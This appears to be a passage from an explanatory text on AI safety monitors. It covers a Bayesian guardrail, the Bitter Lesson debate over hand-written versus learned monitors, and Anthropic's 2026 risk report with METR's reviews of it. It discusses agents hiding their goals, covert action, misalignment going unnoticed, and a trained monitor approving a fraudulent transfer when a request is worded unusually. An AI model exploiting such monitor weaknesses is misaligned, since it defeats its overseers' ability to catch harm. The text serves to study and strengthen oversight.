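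The guardrail is Bayesian, so it weighs several explanations by how probable they are given the evidence. Suppose one explanation has a probability of 90 per cent and gives an action a 0.1 per cent chance of causing harm, while another has a probability of 10 per cent and gives it a 20 per cent chance. The overall risk is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.2, or about 2.1 per cent. With a threshold of 1 per cent, the guardrail would block the action, but a monitor that relied only on the more probable explanation would allow it.

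A monitor without goals would have no reason to help an agent deceive people, which removes one way both could fail together. But it would not be simple, and it could still share the agent's factual mistakes because it would have to learn about the world from much of the same material. Bengio and colleagues write that more research is needed on whether the guardrail could guarantee absolute safety, especially against an agent that hides its goals. They suspect that stronger guarantees would require restrictions on how developers build the agent.

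### The bitter lesson and the worst case

Some people expect hand-designed safety layers to disappear. They draw on "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Sutton observed that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision built human knowledge into their programs, and that general methods able to use more computing power repeatedly overtook those programs. By analogy, a monitor that learns from millions of examples should eventually outperform one that follows hand-written rules.

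Bhave and Khound's tests give this view partial support, since their learned barriers beat the hand-designed one only on the more complicated machines.

The usual reply is that people value a safety layer for its worst case, while Sutton's examples concern average performance. A monitor that lets through one disaster in 1,000 may not be good enough, even though a chess program that loses one game in 1,000 is excellent. The payment agent's $500 limit performs poorly on average, since it approves any small fraud and refuses a legitimate $600 bill, but it caps the daily loss whatever the agent does. A trained monitor might judge nearly every payment correctly and still approve a transfer of the whole balance if somebody words the request unusually.

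The reply settles the matter only where an exact rule covers the harm. Where the harm depends on meaning, a hand-written rule gives no useful worst-case guarantee, and a trained monitor is the only workable option. Sutton's argument also does not count against formal proof, because he lists search as well as learning among the methods that improve with computing power, and looking for a proof is a kind of search.

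### What kept risk low in 2026

Anthropic's risk report gives some indication of how much present safeguards contribute. It argues that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. It also argues that severe misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed if it ran through all of the model's behaviour. The safeguards it describes include isolated test environments, classifiers that block actions, and automated monitors that examine records afterwards.

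In the report, Anthropic considers it "likely" that these safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if the misalignment is known or appears only in certain contexts, but only "somewhat likely" if it is unknown and affects everything the model does. The monitors that run after the model has acted are not runtime assurance in the strict sense, because they can reveal a harmful action but cannot stop it.

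Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument in a review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was indeed low as of July 2026, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

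This is expert judgment rather than measurement. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. The review shows that informed outsiders did not base their reassurance on the safeguards, but it does not show that the safeguards would fail. An inspector might similarly call a car safe because it cannot exceed walking pace, without learning much about its brakes.

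Protection of this kind weakens as models improve. Anthropic shared extensive private data with METR for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research. Later that month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. A developer that relies on its models' limits may therefore not notice when those limits no longer hold.
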